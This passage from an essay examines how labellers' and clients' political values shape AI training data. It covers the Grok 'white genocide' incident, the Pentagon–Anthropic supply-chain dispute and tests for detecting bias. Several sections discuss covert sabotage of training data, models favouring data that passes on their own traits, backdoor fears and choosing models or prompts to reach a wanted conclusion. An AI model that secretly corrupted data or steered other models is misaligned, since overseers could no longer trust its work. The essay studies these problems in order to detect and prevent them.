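A political lean can cause similar trouble. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. The company defended its neutrality, saying it had trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024 (Fortune, 2025). It had to respond even though any lean in Claude might have come from web pages or labellers that no executive had looked at.

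This is a good reason to give the client the final say over what a label means, but a weaker reason to blame the labeller. The Canadian tribunal faulted the airline for not taking reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and a client that never checks a sample of its own training data is open to the same criticism.

### Influence that nobody disclosed

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions, which directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing those instructions. Users noticed the change because the replies were so out of place. If it had affected only answers about South Africa, many users might have assumed those answers were based on the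 evidence.

Clients can't allow for or reject a leaning among their labellers that they don't know about. A housing client that learns nine of its ten labellers support the scheme could hire some labellers who oppose it, review the close calls, or decide that it doesn't mind.

Labellers can only disclose what they know, and someone who is trying to be fair may not realise that they favour one side. A client can reasonably ask who did the labelling and what instructions they had, but it would be unreasonable to treat a labeller's silence about a leaning they hadn't noticed as deceit.

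### A few people deciding for many

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a forerunner of ChatGPT trained on answers that about 40 contractors wrote and ranked. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons between answers. When several judged the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time. The paper acknowledges that this group did not represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them.

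Labellers' influence isn't wrong just because there are few of them. A handful of editors choose a newspaper's front page, and the staff who write a client's brief may be fewer than the labellers who apply it. A better objection is that users can't find out who the labellers are or complain to them, whereas the housing site has an owner with a name and an address. But owning a site doesn't entitle anyone to speak for the residents, so a client who relies on this objection has to accept some limits on its own influence too.

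### What contracts and laws require

Sometimes the client has no choice but to object. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that the order aims to stop the government from buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", and that it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

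The order sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan, and forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements unless the user has prompted those judgements or can readily see them.

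*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, turned these principles into contract terms. It applies to new contracts for language models, and agencies should amend existing ones where practicable. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for further information, such as the results of tests with paired political prompts. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

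Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its contracting staff in an acquisition letter that May. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

It is unclear how much of this applies to labellers. The ban covers intentional encoding, which a labeller who tries to be fair isn't doing. An agency could still demand changes if a model gives lopsided results on paired prompts, whatever the cause. But the memorandum's list of things to ask about leaves out who labelled the data and what instructions they had, although it includes any training work done abroad. The order's example shows that a client can't ask for neutrality without judging what counts as ideology, and anyone testing a finished model faces the same problem.

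The European Union's AI Act deals with training data more directly. Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must have suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, and must state what they assume the data measure. They must take steps to find, prevent and reduce biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose.

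A client that has a system built and puts it into service under its own name counts as a provider, so it can be legally responsible for its labellers' work. These duties would probably not cover the housing site, because ranking posts is not on the high-risk list. They might apply if the town held a referendum on the scheme and the site's owner designed the ranking to influence the vote.

The duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

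### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American procurement memorandum encourages agencies to apply its principles to national security systems but doesn't require them to. A much more serious dispute over a supplier's values arose in national security.

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used special versions of Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On 3 March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

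Officials also objected to values they believed Anthropic had trained into the model. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the department's case for the designation, warned of a "black box" that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". In a podcast interview quoted by Semafor, Michael objected to a "policy bias based on their constitution, their culture, their people". The constitution is Anthropic's published account of the values it wants Claude to have. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports that Michael also said the model's policy preferences could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armour. Yet Michael did not object to Boeing using Claude to design commercial jets. The concern was about military work, where the supplier's values seemed most likely to conflict with the client's purpose.

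On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. By the time of the ruling, the department had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into a model already in use, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter a deployed model, shut it down or see the department's prompts. The department and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it, and the department did not explain in its record why those tests would miss a hidden bias. The remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic, which the government linked to the company's criticism in the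 press.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the opinion at length. This second law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law doesn't require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch. The judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. They concluded that the department "reasonably feared" such manipulation (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

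Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at subversive acts carried out by deception, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, sides with the dissent in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that the ruling could let the government coerce its contractors.

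The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts were interpreting different laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts disagree about why the department acted. Lin found that it wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals majority found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November 2026.

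Neither ruling depended on evidence that Claude's values had skewed any military work. The closest example was the CDC's refused prompts, which the government mentioned repeatedly in its California briefs. The appeals court was concerned with what Anthropic might do in a later version. A clean test of one version can't guarantee that the next will be clean, but this applies to every company that trains models, so it can't by itself justify singling one out.

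A client can still choose suppliers based on whether it trusts them, and Lin accepted that the department was free to pick another vendor. The housing client could drop a supplier whose owner campaigns for the homes without proving that any label was wrong. But it would have to examine the labels to claim that they are biased.

### The client's values are in the data too

Most of these complaints treat the client's wishes as the standard. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) challenged that assumption in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*. They spent several weeks at two data-labelling companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and interviewed 24 people, including labellers, managers and computer-vision practitioners. They found that the interests, values and priorities of people higher up profoundly influenced the work, whereas earlier research had mostly blamed biased labels on the labellers'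 own outlook.

Clients first turned their needs into instructions. Labellers then sorted images into categories that others had chosen, and most people involved treated the categories as a technical matter. The paper describes this using the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of *symbolic power*, the authority to impose meanings that others accept as natural. For example, a labeller who has to sort faces into two genders may come to see those categories as simply part of the task, and so may the engineer who receives the data.

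The choice of companies probably made this influence easier to find. Miceli and colleagues wanted firms with traditional hierarchies, where they could trace decisions to particular people. Both firms also recruited from poor and vulnerable groups, where the researchers expected tensions over power to be more prominent. A freelancer with a vague brief might have more freedom. Scheuerman and colleagues later found that workers' own outlook affected the data where instructions left room for it. Clients and labellers can both influence the same project, since the client may choose the categories while the labeller decides the doubtful cases.

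If the client's values are already in the brief, a test that compares the data with the brief won't reveal them. Suppose the housing site's owner also builds homes, and the brief calls complaints about parking or lost views "selfish" and therefore unconstructive. If 30% of the opponents' otherwise good posts contain such a complaint, compared with 5% of the supporters', this rule alone cuts the opponents' share of an evenly divided dataset from 50% to 42%. A labeller who applies the rule perfectly shows no value-driven bias in the sense used here, because the leaning is in the brief. Tighter instructions wouldn't help the opponents and might make things worse, since a labeller with some discretion could have let through a careful post about parking.

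Some owners have reportedly given labellers openly political instructions. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI, in its training documents, told its labellers (whom it calls "tutors") to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". An owner could sincerely see this as correcting a bias, since there is evidence that most leading models lean left. Studies disagree about the politics of Grok, xAI's model, so the instructions may not have had much effect. But a user who thinks Grok is neutral could still object to the owner's undisclosed influence, just as a client could object to a labeller's.

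Miceli and colleagues propose documenting these power relations along with the data. For the housing site, that would mean recording who decided that complaints about parking were selfish, and why. Residents could then challenge the rule, which they can't do if they see only the ranking it produces.

### When disagreement is information

*Perspectivists* reject the idea that every item has one correct label. They argue that when people disagree about whether a post is constructive, the disagreement reveals something about both the post and the people, and that a dataset should preserve it. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish a weak version of this view from a strong one. In the weak version, a project collects labels from several people, then combines them into one label per item. In the strong version,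 the project keeps the different labels throughout training and testing.

Majority voting can hide disagreement among labellers. If a panel of 60 supporters and 40 opponents judges 1,000 doubtful housing posts and splits along those lines every time, the supporters win all 1,000 votes, and the finished dataset contains no trace of the opponents' judgement. If the site keeps the proportion of votes on each post, it can at least see which posts divide people, and perhaps promote fewer of them. Some researchers train models that represent each labeller separately.

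Disagreement can also come from mistakes, so keeping every label from a badly trained panel would keep its errors too. Someone also has to choose the panel, and one with 90 supporters and 10 opponents would misrepresent the town even if the dataset kept every vote. The site eventually has to decide whether to promote a post, so it has to combine the judgements somehow.

Perspectivism is also a poor defence for a single labeller who settles the doubtful posts according to their own views. Perspectivists want to keep information about where people differ, which one person's labels can't show. Their argument supports hiring several labellers with different views and keeping all their answers.

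### Refusing openly

Sometimes a labeller thinks the work itself is wrong. Some of the data workers in Egypt decline tasks that conflict with their morals. If the housing site asked its labellers to mark down every post by an immigrant, few people would criticise a labeller who declined.

A labeller might instead accept the job and secretly mislabel the posts. Some people would defend that in an extreme case, because it could prevent a harm that would still happen if the labeller refused and someone else did the job. But mislabelling deceives everyone who later relies on the data, including people who had nothing to do with the instruction. It also makes the labeller the only judge of whether the cause is good enough, and a supporter and an opponent of the homes could each feel that conscience required a few false labels.

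When a labeller refuses openly, the client can explain the instruction, change it, hire someone else or abandon the project. If the labeller has misunderstood, they can find out before the mistake does any damage.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, make a similar distinction for an AI system. They want Claude to respect a business customer's right to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants to fix some code, it can raise its concerns but should then try to do it the user's way. It can also decline a task and doesn't always have to say why, but it should make clear that it isn't helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". It should not deliberately do worse work while implying that it is doing its best.

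The constitution also applies this rule to training data. If someone asks Claude for data that could produce a harmful model, it may go ahead, decline or ask for clarification, but it may not corrupt the data. When Claude helps develop other models, it should follow its instructions and the intentions behind them, and not steer those models towards its own views or try to preserve its own traits. A developer might want this rule because of results like Hao and Ho's, in which models favoured training data that would pass on their own traits.

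These are Anthropic's intentions, and the document acknowledges that training is difficult and Claude might not always live up to them. Publishing them lets a client decide whether it wants such a model, and the Pentagon decided that it didn't.

Refusing openly can also be expensive. Anthropic stated its two limits in its terms and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. After the designation, it told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Losing a job would be harder on the labellers in Buenos Aires, many of whom live in slums, than losing contracts would be on a large company. If clients treat open refusal as harshly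 as sabotage, labellers who object will have a reason to hide their objections.

A rule about honesty also can't reach a leaning that the labeller hasn't noticed, and asking about their intentions won't uncover it.

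## Detecting a labeller's values in the data

A leaning that a labeller hasn't noticed can still create a pattern in their choices. To find it, a client has to compare how the labeller treats the two sides of a dispute. Comparing labellers with one another is a more familiar check, but it can't reveal a leaning they share.

### What agreement can't show

Suppose two supporters of the housing scheme go through the same 1,000 posts and each choose 125. They have 110 choices in common, so each has 15 that the other passed over, and both reject the remaining 860. They made the same decision on 97% of the posts. Much of that could be luck, since two people who each picked an eighth of the posts at random would reject most of the same ones. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance:

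$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.97, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, $0.125^2 + 0.875^2 \approx 0.78$. Kappa is about 0.86. Most suppliers would be pleased with this result, since the trained students in Dencker and colleagues' study reached only 0.45 on "constructive" tweets.

But kappa doesn't depend on which side each post is on. If the 1,000 posts were evenly split, the two labellers could have chosen 63 in favour and 62 against, or 100 in favour and 25 against, and kappa would be 0.86 either way. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) distinguish *reliability*, which random errors reduce, from *validity* (how well the labels capture what they are supposed to), which systematic errors reduce. Agreement measures reliability, but a leaning the labellers share is a systematic error and so reduces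 validity.

Selecting labellers by their agreement scores can even remove the fairest one. Suppose a third labeller chooses 125 posts evenly from the two sides and has 95 in common with each of the first two. Kappa with each of them is then about 0.73, and a supplier that drops whoever agrees least with the others would drop this person.

A low agreement score isn't evidence of bias either. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, applied written instructions to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. On one task, the three researchers agreed on 90% of decisions but scored only 0.37 on a measure similar to kappa, because few texts belonged to the category and so chance agreement was high. On another task, clearer instructions raised their score from 0.27 to 0.64.

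Disagreement is more useful for finding the cases that a brief doesn't settle. Nakamura and colleagues gave a set of texts to 13 language models and some of those texts to 165 crowd workers. The models and the crowd workers disagreed most on the texts that divided the researchers. A client could therefore run several models on the pool and look for bias among the posts on which they disagree, although this would miss posts on which the models share a leaning.

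### Comparing selection rates

Suppose one labeller reads 1,000 posts on each side and chooses 150 of those in favour of building and 100 of those against. If both sides had the same chance of selection, the best estimate of that chance would be 12.5%, and the gap between the two rates would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875 \times \left(\frac{1}{1000} + \frac{1}{1000}\right)} \approx 0.0148$$

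The observed gap, 0.05, is about 3.4 times the standard error, so $z \approx 3.4$. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide in fewer than one in a thousand samples. The 95% confidence interval, about 2 to 8 percentage points, is worth reporting alongside $z$ because even a trivial gap is statistically significant in a large enough sample. For example, with 50,000 posts on each side, the difference between 15.5% and 15% would pass the usual test.

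This shows that the labeller chose the two sides at different rates, but the posts in favour may have been better. For example, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found that on X's Community Notes, where users add corrections to posts, 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats were flagged as misleading. Flagging required agreement across a diverse group of users, and Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on the site, so the researchers conclude that political bias can't explain the difference. The agreement rule may not remove all bias, but the ratio alone couldn't have shown whether bias caused the difference.

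Separating clear posts from unclear ones shows where the gap in selection rates arises. Suppose several models agree on 900 of the posts on each side (the clear posts) and split on the other 100. The labeller chose 90 of the clear posts in favour and 85 of the clear posts against, but 60 of the unclear posts in favour and only 15 against. Almost the whole gap then comes from posts where the labeller had to use their own judgement. Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the selection rate twice, first as if every unclear post were rejected and then as if every one were chosen. The right rate could therefore be from 9% to 19% for posts in favour and from 8.5% to 18.5% for posts against. The clear posts give little reason to expect different rates, although the unclear posts could still differ in quality.

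Researchers who study discrimination in lending and policing have the same difficulty. A bank may approve fewer loans for one group because of prejudice, or because of something about the applicants that the researcher can't see. The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at what happens after the decision. If one group's borrowers repay more often, the bank may have accepted only the safest applicants from that group. Similarly, a panel drawn equally from both sides of the housing debate could judge whether the posts the labeller chose are constructive. If the panel judged 85% of the chosen posts that oppose building to be constructive, but only 70% of those that support it, the labeller may have held opponents to a higher standard.

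This *outcome test* can also mislead. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives the example of a bank that lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. One group's borrowers repay 71% of the time and the other's 64%, but only because the first group has more very safe applicants. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) found that this problem produced misleading results in data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

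Gaebler and Goel prove that the two tests are much stronger together, under an assumption about how quality varies within each group. A fair labeller would choose fewer of the opponents' posts only if they were worse on the whole, and then the chosen ones wouldn't be better than the supporters'. So when one side has both a lower selection rate and a higher success rate, as in the housing example, the labeller must have applied a double standard.

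The assumption is most plausible when posts from both sides are equally hard to judge. It held approximately in the data Gaebler and Goel examined on lending, law students, bail and police searches. It might fail if a labeller knows one side's arguments much better and can more easily tell that side's good posts from its bad ones. The result also depends on the panel, which could have its own leanings.

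### Matched pairs

A client can also control for quality by writing the test posts itself. It takes a post in favour of building, writes a version against with the same length, tone and kind of evidence, and mixes both into the labeller's ordinary work. (Testers can put matched prompts to a finished model in much the same way.)

Suppose the labeller judges 400 such pairs. In 335, they choose both posts or neither. In 45, they choose only the post in favour, and in 20, only the post against. If the side made no difference, the 65 split pairs should divide roughly evenly. *McNemar's test* compares the two counts:

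$$\frac{(45 - 20)^2}{45 + 20} \approx 9.6$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and chance would produce 9.6 or more about twice in a thousand tries. The pairs that the labeller treated alike don't enter the formula, but they are needed to calculate the size of the effect. The labeller favoured supporters by a net 25 pairs in 400, or about 6 percentage points.

The result is reliable only if the two versions are well matched. "The new homes will bring traffic" and "the new homes will bring customers" have the same form, but one may have better evidence behind it. If the town's traffic survey favours the opponents, someone writing the supporters' version would have to invent an equally good survey to cite. A writer who supports the scheme may also produce better arguments for it without trying to. People from both sides should therefore write the pairs, and others should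 rate the two versions for quality before the labeller sees them. Labellers who see both versions in one afternoon may recognise the test and make their answers consistent, so the client should space the versions out.

Two items are easier to match when only the speaker's name changes. In an experiment by the political scientists Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, ten people labelled 200 statements from Austrian party manifestos about immigration as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers removed the original party names and randomly added a new one or none. The labellers rated statements as more positive when they seemed to come from the Greens, and as more negative when they seemed to come from the far-right Freedom Party. The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect.

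*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) repeated the experiment with four models, giving each one every statement under all four party names and without a name. The two Llama models gave almost identical answers across ten runs, yet party names still changed the models' labels, so a labeller who answers consistently can still be biased, just as labellers who agree with each other can.

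The estimated effect depends on whether the analysis accounts for differences between statements. Without that adjustment, the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by 13.9 percentage points. With it, the increase was 45.6 points, compared with 22 for people. The larger figure probably describes the effect on a borderline statement, whereas the smaller one is an average that includes statements too clear for a party name to matter. The AI models tested are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

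Labellers aren't always wrong to use the party's name. One of the statements promised "a modern and objective immigration policy", which could mean different things coming from different parties. The name is relevant if labellers were told to judge what the party probably meant. But if they were told to judge only the wording, a label that changes with the name departs from their instructions.

### Separating the labeller from the post

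Ordinary labelling records can also reveal leanings if several people have judged the same posts. A regression can separate how lenient a labeller is from how good a post seems to everyone:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1 - P_{ij}} = a_i + q_j + g\,v_i x_j$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability that labeller $i$ chooses post $j$. The labeller effect $a_i$ is higher for labellers who choose more posts, and the item effect $q_j$ is higher for posts that more labellers choose. $v_i$ is 1 for labellers who support the scheme and 0 for those who oppose it, and $x_j$ is 1 for posts in favour of the scheme and 0 for posts against it. The number of interest is $g$, which measures how much more supporters lean towards posts in favour than opponents do.

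For example, suppose supporters accept 60% of the posts in favour and 50% of those against, while opponents accept 50% and 60%. Leaving aside differences between individual posts, $g$ is about 0.81, which means the odds of accepting a post in favour, relative to a post against, are 2.25 times as high for supporters as for opponents. A difference in quality can't easily explain this, because both groups judged the same posts. But the regression can't show which group follows the brief more closely.

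It also can't detect a leaning that all the labellers share. If they all support the scheme, the posts they favour will look like better posts, and $q_j$ will include the bias. Matched pairs avoid this problem because the client has fixed the quality in advance.

A client that doesn't know its labellers' views can estimate how each of them leans relative to the group. If a labeller accepts 60% of the posts on one side and 50% on the other, the client needs nearly 400 comparable posts from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fair labellers can also look biased by chance. If the client tests 50 of them at the usual 5% level, two or three probably will.

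### What to record, and whether to ask about politics

These tests are impossible if the supplier delivers only the chosen posts and their final labels. Calculating selection rates requires a record of the rejected posts, and a regression requires each labeller's decisions. The client also needs to know which version of the brief applied to each decision, since a rule about sarcasm introduced halfway through could look like a change in a labeller's politics. Assigning posts at random and recording when each labeller saw them helps to distinguish a labeller's leaning from the effect of the order in which they saw the posts. For an AI labeller, the equivalent records are the exact model and prompt.

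Combining labels discards much of this information. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared individual labellers with the majority on eight tasks. On whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 labellers had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. In a sentiment dataset, more than 450 of 1,481 did. Since each labeller's own vote counted towards the majority, their agreement with the other labellers was probably even lower. Some of these labellers may have been careless, but nobody could check that, or learn anything else about them, from the majority labels alone.

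Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing individual labels, preferably anonymously, and documenting how a project recruited people and assigned their work. They also recommend including labellers' backgrounds "when viable to do so responsibly". That condition is hard to meet for political views. A supplier who knows its workers' views could use them to decide whom to dismiss. On a team of ten, the only opponent of the housing scheme could be identified even with names removed. Workers who fear the consequences may also lie about their views, which makes the answers less useful.

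The benefit is uncertain too. In the sentiment data, average agreement with the majority was 0.42 for moderates, 0.40 for conservatives and 0.38 for liberals, and the differences were not statistically significant. Agreement with the majority is an indirect measure, so politics may still have affected the labels. Party politics may also predict someone's views on one housing scheme poorly.

Most clients can probably avoid asking labellers about their views, because matched pairs measure how a labeller treats each side. If a client needs to know whether its whole team leans one way, a voluntary question about the housing scheme is less intrusive than one about voting. An outside researcher could hold the answers and give the client only the group's results.

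### Tracing a model's errors to its examples

Sometimes the client has a dataset but no record of who labelled what. It can still train a model on the data, find the model's mistakes, and work out which training examples contributed to them. The obvious way is to remove each example in turn and train again, but this is far too slow for a large dataset. *Influence functions* estimate the result from a single trained model:

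$$I(i) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{ref}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

$L_{\text{ref}}$ is the model's total error on a small reference set whose labels the client trusts, and $\ell_i$ is its error on training example $i$. $\nabla$ denotes a gradient, which shows how an error changes as the model's parameters change. $H$ describes how sharply the overall training error curves around the trained model, and so how far the parameters would move if example $i$ had slightly more weight. A positive score means that giving the example more weight would increase the error on the reference set.

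In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) tested this on images of handwritten 4s and 9s. They relabelled a random 20% of the 9s as 4s, trained a small network, and calculated each training image's average influence on the network's mistakes. At one cutoff, the scores flagged nearly 90% of the false labels (about 1,070 of 1,190) and only 0.4% of the correct ones (about 40).

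The method worked much less well on chest X-rays, where the researchers changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. The false labels still tended to have higher scores, but many correct labels also had high scores. For one misread scan, only three of the ten most harmful training images had false labels. The researchers suggest the weaker results may be partly because they calculated $H$ for only the last layer of a larger network.

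A labeller's values would affect some kinds of post much more than others, so random errors imitate them only roughly. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, came closer by looking for particular preferences in 15,000 pairs of answers. They changed some labels to favour longer answers and, in a separate test, changed some to favour answers that flattered or agreed with the user. A randomly chosen altered pair had a higher influence score than an unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

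They then applied the method to the original dataset, looking for labels that favoured length. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. They judged 38 of the suspicious pairs correctly labelled and 15 too close to call, so a client should use the scores to choose which examples to review rather than to delete examples automatically.

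How well influence functions detect biased labels depends on the reference set. In Min and colleagues' tests, as few as 50 examples were enough, but the method worked less well when the examples came from a different dataset. A housing client would need examples judged by people from both sides. If the original labellers supplied the reference set, it would share the training data's leaning, and their biased labels could appear helpful. Influence functions also can't score the posts that a labeller passed over, because those never entered the training data.

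### Putting a hidden preference into words

Reading the examples won't reveal a trait, like the fondness for owls, that only the choice of examples passes on. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduced SALVE, a method that searches for a written instruction that would explain the choices.

SALVE adjusts a block of numbers at the start of the model's input, where an instruction would normally go, without changing the model's parameters. It searches for numbers that make the model favour the same answers as the dataset, then has the model put this "soft prompt" into words. Because the first attempt is often generic, SALVE builds the instruction sentence by sentence, trying many possible sentences and keeping the ones that best fit a sample of the data.

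In the most relevant test, the researchers chose 25,000 pairs of answers from a collection of 740,000, using a score designed to promote either flattery or malice. They ran SALVE three times with each of five models. An AI auditor read each recovered instruction and predicted how training on the data would change a model, and a second AI judged whether the predictions included the hidden trait. For almost every model, at least one of the three instructions scored highly. As a control, the researchers ran SALVE on randomly chosen pairs, which almost always produced generic instructions with scores near zero, so the method wasn't finding flattery or malice regardless of the data.

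The recovered instructions can be odd. One for the flattery data included "I will only compliment you", followed by a warning about being judgmental about carbs. The researchers acknowledge that the wording may contain invented details or reflect the model's own biases. SALVE can also recover a trait from data that doesn't pass it on, so finding a trait doesn't prove that a model trained on the data will have it.

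The study used only datasets that the researchers had built to contain a trait. A labeller's leaning would probably be weaker and mixed with many other preferences. The control is a random sample from the same collection, labelled by the same people, so it would contain any leaning that runs through all their labels. Comparing a dataset with this control can help to show that someone chose an unusual subset, but not that the original labels were fair. A client could treat SALVE's output as a suggestion about what to test with matched pairs.

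### When the result depends on the model and prompt

With an AI labeller, it also matters whether another reasonable model or prompt would have given the same result. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined how often the choice of model or prompt changes a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

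The models' labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and 50% with the smallest. The errors included finding a difference that the human labels didn't show, missing one that they did, and getting the direction of a difference wrong. These errors were no less likely on tasks where the human labellers agreed closely.

The researchers call this problem *LLM hacking*, after *p-hacking*, where researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. It can happen by accident but is also easy to do on purpose. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94% of cases where the human labels showed none, and at least one reversed the direction of the difference in 68% of cases where the human labels did show one. A supplier that wanted to show its labels were fair, or a client that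 wanted to show they weren't, could probably find a model and prompt to support its case.

A model can have high overall accuracy and still be biased against one side. Suppose each side of the housing dispute has 1,000 posts, 300 of them constructive. A model labels every post correctly except for 100 constructive posts by opponents, which it marks as unconstructive. Its accuracy is 95%, but it labels 30% of supporters' posts as constructive and 20% of opponents'.

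The 31% figure may overstate the problem today. The study tested no models newer than the GPT-4o generation, and it treated human labels as the truth. It also counted a result as wrong if it crossed the threshold for statistical significance, which a very small change can cause. Its comparisons were with random labels and random conclusions, so they don't show how often a second team of people would have reached a different conclusion.

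Nakamura and colleagues provide some of that missing comparison. On the tasks where people agreed more, the three researchers' average agreement with one another was 0.61, and all but the oldest of the 13 models agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the harder tasks, agreement among the people was 0.28, and the models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a disagreement between a person and a model shouldn't automatically count as the model's mistake.

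That is a good reason not to treat human labels as perfect, but it doesn't show that an AI labeller is unbiased. A model can agree with people as often as they agree with one another and still make most of its errors on one side. The client has to compare the two sides directly, using several models and prompts chosen before it sees any results, and report all the results. It also needs a random sample of posts labelled by people with different views, because changing the model or prompt wouldn't reveal a bias that all the models share.

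## Reducing the influence while data are chosen and labelled

A client can try to prevent a leaning by changing the brief, the posts labellers see, the people who label them, or the way engineers combine the results. Experiments have tested some of these methods, but the case for others rests mostly on statistical reasoning.

### One rule or a range of opinions

The housing brief doesn't say whether labellers should apply the client's idea of "constructive" or their own. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that every project should decide this at the start. Under a *prescriptive* brief, labellers apply one rule that the client has written down. Under a *descriptive* brief, they give their own opinions, and the client keeps the differences between their answers. Röttger and colleagues think most language datasets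 were built with neither approach, so their labels don't consistently record opinions or follow a rule.

Sixty people labelled 200 tweets as hateful or not, in three groups of 20. One group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, and the third answered the same question with only a short definition. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78 with the detailed guidelines, 0.20 for personal opinions and 0.15 with the short definition. People who had only the definition apparently fell back on their own views. The housing brief doesn't even define "constructive", so it would probably do no better.

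High agreement doesn't make a rule fair, since labellers might also reach 0.78 with guidelines that class complaints about parking as selfish. But residents can at least read and challenge a written rule. Writing the rules takes work. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages, and Röttger and colleagues accept that no guidelines cover every case.

Descriptive labelling is expensive because it takes dozens or hundreds of people per item to represent a population's opinions. One project collected ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. The housing site has to rank every post by some standard, so a prescriptive brief suits it better. It could still survey 100 residents about 50 posts first to find out which kinds residents disagree about, since those need a rule.

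### Turning "constructive" into questions

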